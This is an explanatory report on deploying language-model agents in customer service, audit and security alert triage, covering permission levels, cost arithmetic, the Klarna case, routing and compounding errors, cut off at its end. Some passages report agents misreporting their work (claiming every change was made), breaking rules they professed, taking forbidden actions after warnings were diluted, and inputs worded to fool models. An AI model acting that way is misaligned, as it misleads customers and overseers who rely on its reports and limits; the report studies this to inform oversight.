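# Language-model agents in customer service, audit and security work, and how to oversee them

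## What these agents are and what they do in the three functions

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. By itself it can only write. An agent is a language model connected to other programs, called tools, such as an order database or a payment system. It works towards a goal over several steps and chooses each step itself. Companies now use agents to answer customers, check financial and other records, and sort alerts from their security software.

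What counts as an agent is partly a matter of convention. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems" that rely on language models to reason, plan and act. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines an agentic system as one that pursues a goal over several steps without a person instructing it at each one. By that test, a program that finds an order, works out that a refund is due and pays it is an agent, but a chatbot that finds the right help page and rephrases it is not.

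### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank and asks for her £240 back. Ordinary program code receives the message, attaches her account number and passes both to a router, the component that selects which model, specialist agent or person gets a message next. The router may be a short list of rules or a small language model. Here it sends the message to the agent for refunds rather than the one for delivery questions.

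That agent needs the order but has no direct access to the database. So it writes a tool call, which is a request to another program that names the tool and fills in the details the tool requires, in this case the order number. Program code carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Mohammadi and colleagues split this process into decisions that can each go wrong. The model must decide whether it needs a tool, which one to use, which details the tool takes and what values to give them. A correctly formatted call can still contain an invented order number. If that number matches another customer's order, the agent will go on to reason about the wrong purchase.

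The agent has the order record and the shop's refund policy in its input, and it proposes to pay £240 to the card the customer used. Before paying, the code sends the proposal, the record and the policy to a second-opinion model, which is a model call that checks what another model call has written or proposes to do. This can be a different model or the same one with different instructions. The FRC sees a use for both, because different models have different biases, and even a single model can review its earlier work meaningfully if the second prompt gives it different priorities. If the check found a problem, the code would send the proposal back to the agent for another try or pass it to a member of staff.

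The proposal passes, but the shop also requires a person to approve refunds above £100. This rule is written in program code, not in any model's instructions. An employee reads the complaint, the record and the proposal, and approves the refund. That employee is the human in the loop, meaning a person who directs, approves or reviews an agent's work while it runs. A manager who reads a sample of last month's conversations also does useful work, but that review cannot stop this refund. The agent then makes another tool call, to the payment system, and writes to the customer.

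The workflow is the arrangement of model calls, program code and human decisions that the case has passed through. If the router was a model, this simple workflow took six model calls: one each to route the message, request the order, draft the proposal, check it, request the payment and write the reply. The FRC warns that a chain like this can distort information even when each component works as it should.

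Designers decide how much of the path to fix in advance. In the FRC's terms, a workflow engine controls which component runs when, what prompt it gets and which tools it may call, while an orchestrator is a language model that interprets the goal and may plan the steps. Giving the orchestrator more freedom often makes the system more flexible but may also make it riskier. The shop in the example fixed most of the path, and its agent decided only what to look up and what to propose. Even so, the same message might get different answers, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Mohammadi and colleagues give this variation as a reason why agents need different tests from ordinary software.

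### The work in each function

In customer service, the agents answer questions such as when a parcel will come, how to cancel a contract or what a guarantee covers. They also change customers' accounts by issuing refunds, moving bookings or correcting addresses. A wrong change takes effect at once, while a wrong answer misleads a customer who may not act on it.

Audit work starts from existing records. An agent can search journal entries (the individual postings in a company's ledger) for amounts or pairs of accounts that make no sense. It can also compare expense claims with receipts and the travel policy, or check recorded sales calls for a warning that the seller was required to read out.

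The FRC also gives a hypothetical example in which an auditor looks for the contracts most likely to involve a mistake in reported revenue. The system first splits the contracts into indexed passages. A language model then extracts the passages that may indicate risk, such as a refund clause or a contract length over a set limit. Some of these need no further evaluation, and the model evaluates the rest using a separate prompt for each type of risk. A calculating component turns the results into a score for each contract, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. The model can pass a doubtful passage to a person, but people designed the whole sequence of steps.

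The word "audit" covers different activities. In a statutory audit, which the law requires, an independent auditor examines a company's annual accounts and signs an opinion on whether they are free of serious misstatement. The audit provides what the FRC calls "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", and the auditor is responsible for the opinion. "Soft audit" has no fixed definition. Here it means an informal internal check of records, claims or conversations that produces flags for follow-up but no signed opinion. A company that runs the expense and sales-call checks for its own information is doing a soft audit. The contract example is part of a statutory audit, because the scores determine which evidence the auditor gathers before signing. Many companies also have an internal audit department. Its work falls between the two kinds, because the department reports formally to the board or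 management but outsiders do not rely on its signature.

Software that monitors a company's computers and networks sends security alerts to a team in the security operations centre, or SOC. The team's first task is alert triage, deciding which alerts are harmless and which need investigation. According to the literature review *AI-Augmented SOC* (2025), first-line analysts judge each alert using system logs, network traffic and information on known threats, and pass complicated cases to more senior colleagues. Centres often process more than 10,000 alerts a day, over half of them false alarms. An agent can gather the same evidence and propose a verdict, and some agents also act. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, lists blocking internet addresses and updating blacklists among the tasks security teams have given them.

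### How the functions differ

| | Customer service | Audits and soft audits | Alert triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | Customers, in their own words | Staff, suppliers and record systems, sometimes the very people under review | Security software, whose records may describe an attacker's activity |
| Whether the company can undo an action | A changed address, yes; a paid refund, with difficulty | A flag, yes; an accusation or a signed opinion, hardly | A blocked address, yes; a theft of data after a wrongly closed alert, no |
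| How soon an error shows | A wrong refusal within days; a wrong payment perhaps never | At the next review, years later or never | A false alarm on inspection; a missed break-in often after months |
| Who bears the harm | The customer, or the company that overpays | Staff under false suspicion; investors and lenders who trust the accounts | The company and the people whose data it holds |

Errors are easiest to notice in customer service, but mostly when they hurt the customer. A customer is likely to complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but has little reason to complain about receiving £240 too much. A shop that judges its agent by complaints will therefore miss the mistakes that cost it money.

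In audit work, missing a problem is more serious than raising a false flag, because a person can dismiss the flag but may never look at an item the agent missed. The hypothetical firm in the FRC's contract example has this problem because its method does not require anyone to check the score of each contract. The firm asks its auditors to watch for signs, while testing the selected contracts, that the others carry more risk than expected. In security, a miss can also stay hidden for a long time. *AI-Augmented SOC* cites an average of 204 days for an organisation to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it.

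The source of the input also matters because some people may word their input to fool the language model. A customer who wants an undeserved refund may do this, as may an intruder who wants an alert closed. Few people write ledger entries for that purpose, while a fraudulent expense claim may or may not be worded to fool the model.

### How far use has spread by late 2026

The growth over the past year came mainly from large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran itself in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

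The numbers are much lower for any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey figures in which 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 9% in service operations and 5% in risk, legal and compliance. These categories match customer service, audit and security only loosely, but the figures suggest that agents working at scale were uncommon in all three in mid-2026.

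In customer service, spending on AI has grown faster than the returns from it. Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice to managers, surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets had grown by 2%. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reported that in Gartner's survey of 275 service leaders in July and August, only 4% of organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI.

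The 4% figure compares results with hopes, and a project can pay for itself and still fall short of an optimistic forecast. The trade publication CX Dive covered a different Gartner analysis, of 432 uses of AI in customer service. About a quarter produced a positive return, another quarter lost money and 11% broke even. For the remaining 42%, the managers did not know. The share with a positive return could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds, a range that reflects the companies' bookkeeping as much as the technology. Tinkoff and colleagues found that service operations were among the functions where respondents most often reported that AI had cut costs, though only 37% of all respondents saw any contribution to their organisation's operating profit. All these figures cover AI in general, from simple chatbots upwards, and none is for agents alone.

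Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that they were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool as to the company's own chatbot.

Internal auditors use AI widely, but mostly for tasks that don't need an agent. Gartner (2026) polled 743 audit professionals at a webinar. According to IT-Online, 93% of them reported some use of AI and 38% had a strategy for it. They typically used it for planning, drafting and reviewing drafts. Gartner found that 30% used it for audit testing and 12% for quality assurance reviews. The webinar audience was not a random sample, and it came mainly from internal audit departments rather than the accounting firms that sign statutory opinions, such as EY, which has its own audit platform.

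Estimates of AI use in security teams vary, and vendors paid for most of them. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells agents that investigate alerts, had AI in full production. A survey published a month earlier by the security vendor Flashpoint gave a more cautious picture. Palmer writes that 25% of security teams in that survey actively used agents, 20% were running a closed pilot and 20% had no plans to try them. One respondent objected that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow".

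The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) draws on answers from 444 practitioners and 69 executives. SANS trains security staff, and the survey's sponsors included Dataminr, a security vendor that advertises its sponsorship in its own *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*. The survey found that 79% of security operations centres used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. In the other centres, analysts often adopt tools on their own, with no agreed way to validate the results (Muncaster, 2026, *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*). Much of the spread between the surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. Security software used machine learning long before language models existed, so the 79% includes much use of tools that are not agents in any sense. Flashpoint's 25% comes closest to measuring the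 use of agents.

Dropzone AI's survey also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. The company profits from that message, but if the 55% figure is even roughly right, alerts would often go uninvestigated without an agent.

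## Choosing which cases an agent may handle

Whether an agent is good enough for a job depends partly on who would do the job otherwise. An agent that gets some verdicts on security alerts wrong may still be an improvement if nobody would otherwise look at them. But an equally accurate agent may be a poor replacement for a trained employee who handles customers' requests to change their passwords. A company therefore has to decide whether an agent is good enough for each type of case, such as a damaged parcel or a disputed invoice, and for each type of action the agent could take in it.

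### A ladder of permissions

To decide which cases an agent may handle, a company can rank actions by how much damage a mistake can do and whether the company can reverse the mistake. This gives four levels, and an agent with permission for one level normally has permission for the levels below it.

| Step | Customer service | Audits and soft audits | Alert triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from documents | Explain the guarantee | Explain the travel policy | Explain what a type of alert means |
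| Read an account or record | Say where a parcel is | Compare a claim with its receipt | Look up a user's recent logins |
| Make a reversible change | Move a booking | Flag a claim for follow-up | Block an internet address for an hour |
| Make an irreversible change | Pay a refund | Send a supplier an accusation | Erase a laptop |

An agent that only answers from documents needs no access to customer data, so its mistakes can misinform customers but cannot expose or alter their data. But it saves little work, since many customers could have found the same answer on a help page.

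Many customers ask about their own order or payment, and the agent must read their account to answer. Reading an account doesn't change it, but a company cannot take back data that it has shown to the wrong person. Program code should therefore confirm who the customer is and give the agent access to only that person's records.

An agent that may make reversible changes can finish a case itself instead of telling the customer how to finish it. Most of these changes can be reversed only for a while. For example, a shop can correct a wrong delivery address only if someone notices the mistake before the parcel leaves the warehouse. This is a good reason to send the customer a confirmation of every change.

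Letting an agent make irreversible changes offers the largest savings, because a case can end without any work by staff. Companies can make some of these changes reversible by delaying them. For example, a company could send a warning to the old login address and wait 24 hours before the new one takes effect, so that the real owner has time to object. Where a delay is impractical, the company can set a low limit on the amount or require a person's approval, as the shop did for the £240 coffee machine.

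The same agent can have different permissions for different cases. It might refund a broken mug by itself but only read the account when a widow writes about her late husband's debts. It can also prepare an action that it isn't allowed to carry out, such as a refund for an employee to approve. The safest way to enforce these limits is to give the agent only the tools it needs for what it is allowed to do in each case, because a model may ignore an instruction not to use a tool it has.

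### The break-even rule

The ladder ranks the risks but does not tell a company how far up to go. For that it needs a comparison of costs. Handing over a type of case pays off when

**saving per case > extra error rate × average harm per error**

The saving is the cost of having a person handle the case minus the cost of the agent, including any human review of its work. The extra error rate is the agent's error rate minus that of the people it would replace. The harm should include losses to customers as well as to the company, because otherwise a wrongly refused refund would be counted as a profit.

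Suppose the agent saves $5 per case and makes mistakes in 5% of cases, compared with 3% for staff. The company gains by using the agent only if the average error does less than $250 of harm, because at $250 the harm from the extra 2 percentage points of errors cancels the saving (0.02 × $250 = $5).

A mistaken $40 refund costs about $40. If the agent saves $5 per case but its error rate is 2 percentage points higher than the staff's, the expected extra harm is $0.80 per case, and the company comes out $4.20 ahead. The saving would disappear if the agent's error rate were 12.5 percentage points higher than the staff's. A mistaken change of login details may give a thief control of the account, including any stored payment cards. If such a mistake does $2,000 of harm on average, the expected extra harm at the same error rates is $40 per case, eight times the saving. To break even, the agent's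 error rate would have to be within a quarter of a percentage point of the staff's. Both requests may take the agent a minute and look equally routine in the conversation.

The average harm is also the hardest of the three numbers to measure. Suppose that 99 out of 100 extra errors cost $20 each and the other costs $20,000. The average is about $220, so the agent passes the test. But a trial with 1,000 cases would produce only about 20 extra errors, and if the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that none of them is a $20,000 error. The company would then estimate the harm at $20 per error and think the agent passed by a much wider margin than it did.

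The margin is thin. If two errors in 100 are expensive instead of one, the average cost of an error rises to about $420 and the company loses an average of $3.39 per case. Even then, a trial of the same size would miss all the expensive errors two times out of three. More trials help, but limiting the possible loss helps more. If code stops the agent from paying out more than $100, the company no longer has to estimate how often it would pay $20,000.

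Two agents, or an agent and an employee, can also have the same error rate but do different amounts of harm. The company should then calculate the expected harm for each separately and compare the difference with the saving. Suppose an agent and an employee both make mistakes in 3% of cases, but the employee's typical mistake costs $30 and the agent's costs $300. The agent adds an average of $8.10 of harm per case, even though the extra error rate is zero and the rule therefore seems to favour the agent at any saving.

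Companies can easily overestimate savings too. An agent usually gets the simplest cases, which take staff the least time, so an estimate based on the average cost of a conversation overstates what the company saves. Supervising the agent reduces the savings further. Gartner (2026), in *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals*, warned software vendors that customers who had expected to cut staff were now checking how much human oversight the agents needed.

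### A field experiment on refunds without returns

Refunds offer some direct evidence on whether an irreversible action can be worthwhile. *When AI Decides*, a working paper by Fang, Wu and colleagues, reports a randomized field experiment with nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. Customers in the control group had to return the product to get a full refund. Those in the treatment group received an AI-generated offer of a partial refund and could keep the product.

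The platform paid out more in refunds under the new policy, but it spent less on processing, and customers who saw the offers bought more afterwards. These gains outweighed the extra refunds, so the policy raised profit. Fang and colleagues also found signs that some customers strategically adapted their requests to the new policy.

The random assignment and the size of the experiment make this unusually good evidence that the policy as a whole caused the increase in profit. It is weaker evidence about the AI's judgement, because the treatment group had both an AI making the offer and the chance to keep the product, while the other group had neither. Customers may just have liked avoiding a trip to the post office, in which case a fixed rule, such as half the price back on anything under $30, might have done as well. Separating the two effects would take a third group that received returnless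 offers from a fixed rule or from staff.

The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so other companies cannot use them in the break-even rule. The profit also may not last. Customers learn which complaints produce an offer, so an error rate measured in the first months may be too low for later ones. Photographs are also becoming less reliable as proof of damage. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of the problem among merchants and platform workers, notes that online shops typically settle disputes on the assumption that digital evidence is truthful. A shop that lets an agent decide refunds from photographs should limit them to small amounts.

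The platform's profit also doesn't measure the effect on sellers, who may see refunds differently. In *Delegating Returnless Refund Authority to Sellers*, Lin studied a platform that let its highly rated sellers decide on returnless refunds. These sellers rejected opportunistic requests more often and improved their service, although negotiating with customers became more costly. An agent's error rate can therefore depend on whose interests the company considers when it defines an error.

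### Klarna's automation and its return to human support

Statements by Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, support neither the claim that agents can replace customer service staff nor the claim that they cannot, though people cite the company as proof of both.

In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. The assistant dealt with refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and incorrect invoices, and customers could still ask for a person. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve profit by $40 million that year. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, rated the assistant as highly as human staff, and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

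The announcement included no error rate. The fall in repeat inquiries suggests that the assistant solved more problems, but some customers may have given up instead. Klarna also did not distinguish between explaining a refund and paying one, which are three steps apart on the ladder. Part of the gain may have come from a weak starting point. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reported that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski admitted Klarna had not been especially good at phone menus and help pages. A company that already answers simple questions through menus and help pages has less to gain from an assistant.

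The supposed reversal came in May 2025, when Siemiatkowski said in an interview in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began to recruit its own remote staff, who could work when they liked, starting with a pilot of two people. It hoped that these staff would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through outside firms.

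Klarna did not take work away from the assistant. Mousico, in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, quotes the company describing the pilot as "not a step back from automation". Siemiatkowski wanted AI to do basic tasks, such as checking whether a payment had arrived, and skilled staff to take complex problems, where customers were more satisfied with a person. According to CXM (2025), Klarna said that by the third quarter of 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million.

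These staff equivalents are rough. The 2024 figures imply that a human agent handles about 3,300 conversations a month. In 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, equal to the work of about 800 people (quoted in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*). That implies about 1,600 errands per person. An errand may take more than one conversation, but Klarna's count of replaced workers clearly depends on how it converts workload into staff.

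Klarna and its critics still disagree about quality. Leggett, an analyst, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost staff with valuable knowledge. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not fallen. Both may be right if the assistant did well on the many easy questions and badly on a smaller number of hard ones, because the hard ones would barely lower the average satisfaction score. Siemiatkowski also disputes that anyone lost a job, saying the outsourced agents moved to their employers' other clients.

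In early 2026 he described the same arrangement on a podcast, with AI answering the easy questions and human contact becoming a "VIP experience", as CX Dive reported. He still expected to rely less on outsourced staff. Klarna (2026) reported that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter, up 14% from a year earlier. Active customers grew by 8% and revenue by 27%. The increase in cost may reflect the new spending on people, but the category covers more than customer service.

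Klarna has since moved to an agent with broader permissions. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced an assistant that finds products, buys them and handles returns. Klarna opened a waiting list and, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026), admitted only a small group of users at first. Limiting the number of users is another way to start narrowly when an agent has broad permissions.

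### Starting wide or starting narrow

The main argument for automating widely from the start is that a company forgoes savings on every case it leaves to staff, and those customers wait longer for an answer. Employees also make mistakes, which companies tend to tolerate because they are used to them. A company that tries its agent only on the easiest questions will not find out how it does on the others. Klarna's first month shows that a very broad launch can work at least well enough for the company to keep expanding it.

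Managers may also start with a wide range of cases simply because executives are pressing them to use AI. DesignRush cites a Gartner finding that 91% of customer service leaders were under pressure from executives to introduce AI in 2026. Most of their cases may still be unsuitable for an agent. In one large trial at the Chinese marketplace Taobao, fewer than 10% of chats qualified for the agent, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

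A company has the most reason to start with a narrow set of cases when it doesn't know how often errors will be expensive. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases a month, if one in 100 of the extra errors costs $20,000, waiting a month forgoes a net gain of about $6,000. If two in 100 do, waiting avoids a loss of about $34,000. A company that thinks the two rates equally likely should wait if it uses the time to find out which is right. It could have staff review each action the agent proposes before it is carried out, and record what the wrong ones would have cost. This gives up much of the saving for a while, but the expensive errors that staff catch do no damage.

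For most companies, it is sensible to let an agent answer questions and look up records for many types of case from the start, as long as code restricts whose records it can see. The agent should get permission to make payments or change login details for one type of case at a time, with a limit on each action and on the daily total. The daily limit matters because an agent can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of cases before anyone notices.

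Security teams have a stronger reason to let an agent read a wide range of alerts from the start. If more than half of alerts get no investigation, an agent that gathers evidence on them can find break-ins that nobody else would have looked for. Letting it close alerts that an analyst would otherwise have read is riskier, because one wrongly closed alert can do far more harm than the saved analyst time is worth.

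## Routing messages between model calls

When permissions depend on the type of case, they work only if the system recognises the type. A shop that lets its agent refund broken mugs, but not settle a dead customer's debts, relies on the router to tell the two apart. Several more model calls and tools then handle the message, each working with what the previous one passed on.

### The path of a message

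Suppose a customer writes that her kettle leaks and that the shop sent another parcel to her old address. The router first labels the message by the kind of request it contains. This message contains two requests about different orders, so a router that allows only one label per message may drop one request or mix the two up. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes an agent that treated several returns, an order change and an address change as one job and confused evidence from different orders. A version that labelled the request as complex and checked each part before making a change handled it correctly.

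A simple table in the code can then send messages about leaks to the returns agent and messages about wrong addresses to the delivery agent. The choice of model may also depend on difficulty, with a cheap model tracking parcels and a more capable one handling disputes.

The specialist usually needs documents. Code turns the customer's words into a search query, often with the help of another model call, and adds the best-matching passages to the specialist's input. If the search returns the guarantee for a different kettle, the agent may summarise it accurately and still give the wrong answer.

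The agent then makes its tool calls, such as looking up both orders and booking a return. Finally, a model call assembles the reply. Code can insert amounts, dates and order numbers from the records, which gives the model fewer chances to miscopy them. The reply should mention only actions that the tools have confirmed. The agent that confused the orders told its customer that everything had been updated.

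### Sierra's multi-model design

Sierra's *Constellation of models* describes the customer-service agents the company sells, which combine more than 15 models. Fast models look up orders, because callers notice delays. Others specialise in spotting suspicious behaviour, following long policies or getting the tone right, and supervisory models check the work.

Sierra uses many models and needs a plan for when one becomes unavailable. *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably*, a paper from Sierra, explains that several providers often offer the same model, so the system can switch providers without changing the model. Each task also has an ordered list of models that Sierra has already validated. The router moves down the list only when the preferred model lacks capacity. It does not switch models if the task needs a function that only one model has, or if switching would change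 the tone of a reply the customer can already see.

Moving all the traffic to a second provider at once could overload it, push the traffic back to the first and start the cycle again. Sierra therefore cuts a provider's share of traffic sharply when that provider starts refusing requests, then restores the share gradually. If capacity is still short, the system drops the least important requests first.

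An earlier account, Sierra's *A more reliable inference layer for foundation models*, reports that customers had no downtime during several outages, one of which lasted hours. The delay for the slowest 1% of requests fell by more than 70%, partly because Sierra sent a second copy of any request that took too long. These are the company's own figures, and they measure speed and availability. Sierra acknowledges that silently switching models can change an agent's decisions, but does not report how often its validated replacements lead to different decisions.

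The replacement model also needs a record of what has happened so far. Salesforce, which has built automatic switching into its Agentforce product, sets how many turns of the conversation the new model receives. If it receives too few, the customer may have to repeat an order number.

### When the replacement behaves differently

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing the model affects an agent's compliance with rules. They gave three openly available models the same role description, rules and notes on past decisions, and tested them on workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. After the agent chose an option, they sent a second message challenging its choice.

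Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules before the scenarios, in all 5,760 runs. In the main condition, Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Repeating the test with the same model changed these rates by less than one percentage point. A company that replaced Gemma with GLM would have seen violations rise from about 290 to 620 per 10,000 such cases. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM was within random variation, and the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek only slightly exceeded it.

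The company therefore has to test a new model in situations where following the policy is inconvenient, because asking the model whether it will follow the policy is a useless test. Instructions may also need rewriting for the new model, since the role description and notes raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models.

Many developers seem to skip this work. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced models that their providers had withdrawn. Only 11% of the code changes added a line to test or evaluate the output, and 8% changed the prompts, though some developers may have tested elsewhere. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a change of model like a new release and retesting every model call in the chain, from the first safety check to the formatting of the reply.

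### A fixed sequence or an orchestrating model

An orchestrator is more flexible than a fixed sequence in code, but riskier. If a customer asking for a refund mentions that the coffee machine gave her an electric shock, a fixed sequence will carry on with the refund unless its designers included a branch for dangerous products. An orchestrator might detect the danger without such a branch, but it might also skip a required check.

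*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this second problem cannot be solved in the prompt. An orchestrator's choice of the next step varies from run to run, so an instruction to verify the customer before changing an address only makes the check likely. Code can guarantee that the check runs, but a model asked to judge the result may still judge it incorrectly.

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared a fixed sequence of steps with an orchestrator, a language model that chooses the steps, for translating COBOL programs into Python. Both used the same models, prompts and tools. The fixed sequence was cheaper, since the orchestrator used up to 3.5 times as much text per successful translation. The fixed sequence's programs gave the right output in 96% to 97% of tests, at most half a percentage point more than the orchestrator's,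 and its worst runs were slightly better. But the orchestrator more often produced a program that passed every test, in 91% to 94% of runs compared with 87% to 91%. The orchestrator's advantage matters more when a result is useful only if all of it is correct.

The evidence from customer service favours showing one model the whole procedure. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in simulated conversations about travel bookings, video-call problems and insurance claims, with 200 conversations per design in each field. In one design, code showed the model only the instructions for the current step, and an extra model call chose the next step wherever the procedure branched. In the other, the model had the entire procedure in its prompt and kept track of its own progress.

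| | Failures with step-by-step instructions | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings | 24% | 11.5% |
| Video-call support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

In the insurance conversations, a wrong choice at one branch caused errors in later steps. Misclassifying a claim led to the wrong questions, then to a wrong decision about coverage. Putting the whole procedure in the prompt cost 30% to 40% more per conversation, or about 22 cents instead of 17 for an insurance claim.

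A model from the same family as the agents judged the conversations, which could have biased the result. But when Dennis and colleagues rescored them with another company's model, 11 of 15 comparisons still significantly favoured the single prompt and none favoured the other design. The judges scored transcripts, so the experiment does not show how often either design would have paid the wrong person.

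These results are compatible with the case for code, because the step-by-step design still left the choice of branch to a model and withheld the rest of the procedure from the model talking to the customer. For most customer-service work, it makes sense to give one model the whole procedure and have it conduct the conversation, while code controls identity checks, spending limits and approvals.

### Errors that arise between components

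Testing each component separately will not find every problem, because errors can arise from the way components work together. The FRC calls this danger "combination risk" and divides it into amplification, information distortion and interface risk.

Amplification means that later steps magnify a small error. In one test in *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), AI models built support agents from a company's documents, which no longer stated which team handled requests to export audit logs. In all seven builds, the model guessed a team, for example by taking one from a list of emergency contacts. The finished agents then routed 61 requests to a team with no rule to support the choice, 55 of them on the first turn of the conversation. In the runs that avoided the error, the agents had not noticed the missing rule but had waited to collect all the details before assigning a team. A router needs to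 be able to answer "no rule applies" and pass those cases to a person.

Information distortion means that content changes as it passes between steps, even if each component does its job. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a warning that an action lacked a required approval. A reviewing model correctly identified the problem, another call wrote a hand-off note, and a third chose what to do from that note without seeing the original policy. In one example, the task was to send a document outside the company before a deadline. The note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the last model then asked to send the document.

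When models received the warning unchanged, none chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97% of the notes had lost or weakened the warning, and 32% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Notes that deferred responsibility for the problem led to forbidden actions in 61% of runs. Sun and colleagues designed these hand-offs to make the warning likely to be lost or weakened, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary workflows. Light summarising weakened a quarter of the warnings but led to no forbidden actions.

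Adding an explicit label that the action must stop reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left it at 73%. A hand-off note should therefore have a separate field that says whether the next step may go ahead. It should also state the unmet condition, who can resolve it and what to do in the meantime.

Goals can change in the same way. The FRC warns that an orchestrator's understanding of its goal may drift when the system repeatedly compresses the original instructions to save space. A request to find invoices the company paid twice could become a request to find similar invoices, and the agent might then do the wrong task well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats goal drift as a separate problem from falling accuracy. Drift is less likely if the system keeps the original goal in a record outside the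 conversation and uses code to add it to the input at each step.

Interface risk is the risk that components fail to communicate as intended. Suppose the order database stores prices in pence and the payment tool expects pounds. The £240 refund for the coffee machine becomes £24,000, even though each component works as designed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that an agent sorting insurance claims should pass on fields such as the policy number, incident date and amount instead of a paragraph. Fields would prevent the refund error only if their definitions included the unit.

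Information can also be lost. In at least 29 of 292 builds in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator that delegated programming to other agents failed to pass on details it had. Most of these failures occurred in a compliance-review task, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found similar failures in simulated company workflows, where agents also delegated work to the wrong specialist or before earlier steps were complete.

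### How errors add up

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

**chance that every step succeeds = pⁿ**

If each step is 98% reliable, five steps all succeed 90% of the time, and ten steps all succeed 82% of the time. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 messages a month with ten steps per message would make at least one error on about 1,830 of them each month. To handle 95% of its messages without any errors, it would need each step to be 99.5% reliable.

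The calculation assumes that nothing later in the chain repairs an error. If a check at each step corrects half of the errors, each step becomes 99% reliable and all ten succeed 90% of the time. Errors may also be related. In an extreme case, the same 2% of messages, perhaps those in a language the models handle badly, fail at every step and the rest go through without a mistake. The overall success rate is then 98%, not 82%, but one group of customers suffers all the failures.

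Measured success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single tasks. From that rate, the formula predicts 35% success on a chain of 20, but the model achieved 72.7%. The gap is probably due partly to real competence and partly to the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result in a chain.

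*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that several models did worse on long tasks than their results on short tasks would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At constant reliability, it would complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. A step's reliability can therefore depend on the length of the whole task.

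Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones, because they stay in the text that the model reads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about a third of failures in a simulated online shop resembled this pattern, though deciding which steps were wrong is partly subjective. The formula gives a quick first estimate of the chain's error rate and a good reason to remove unnecessary steps, but a company has to test the whole chain to learn the actual rate.

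### Where errors enter long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. A language model read each run in full, looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and recorded what happened to that error afterwards.

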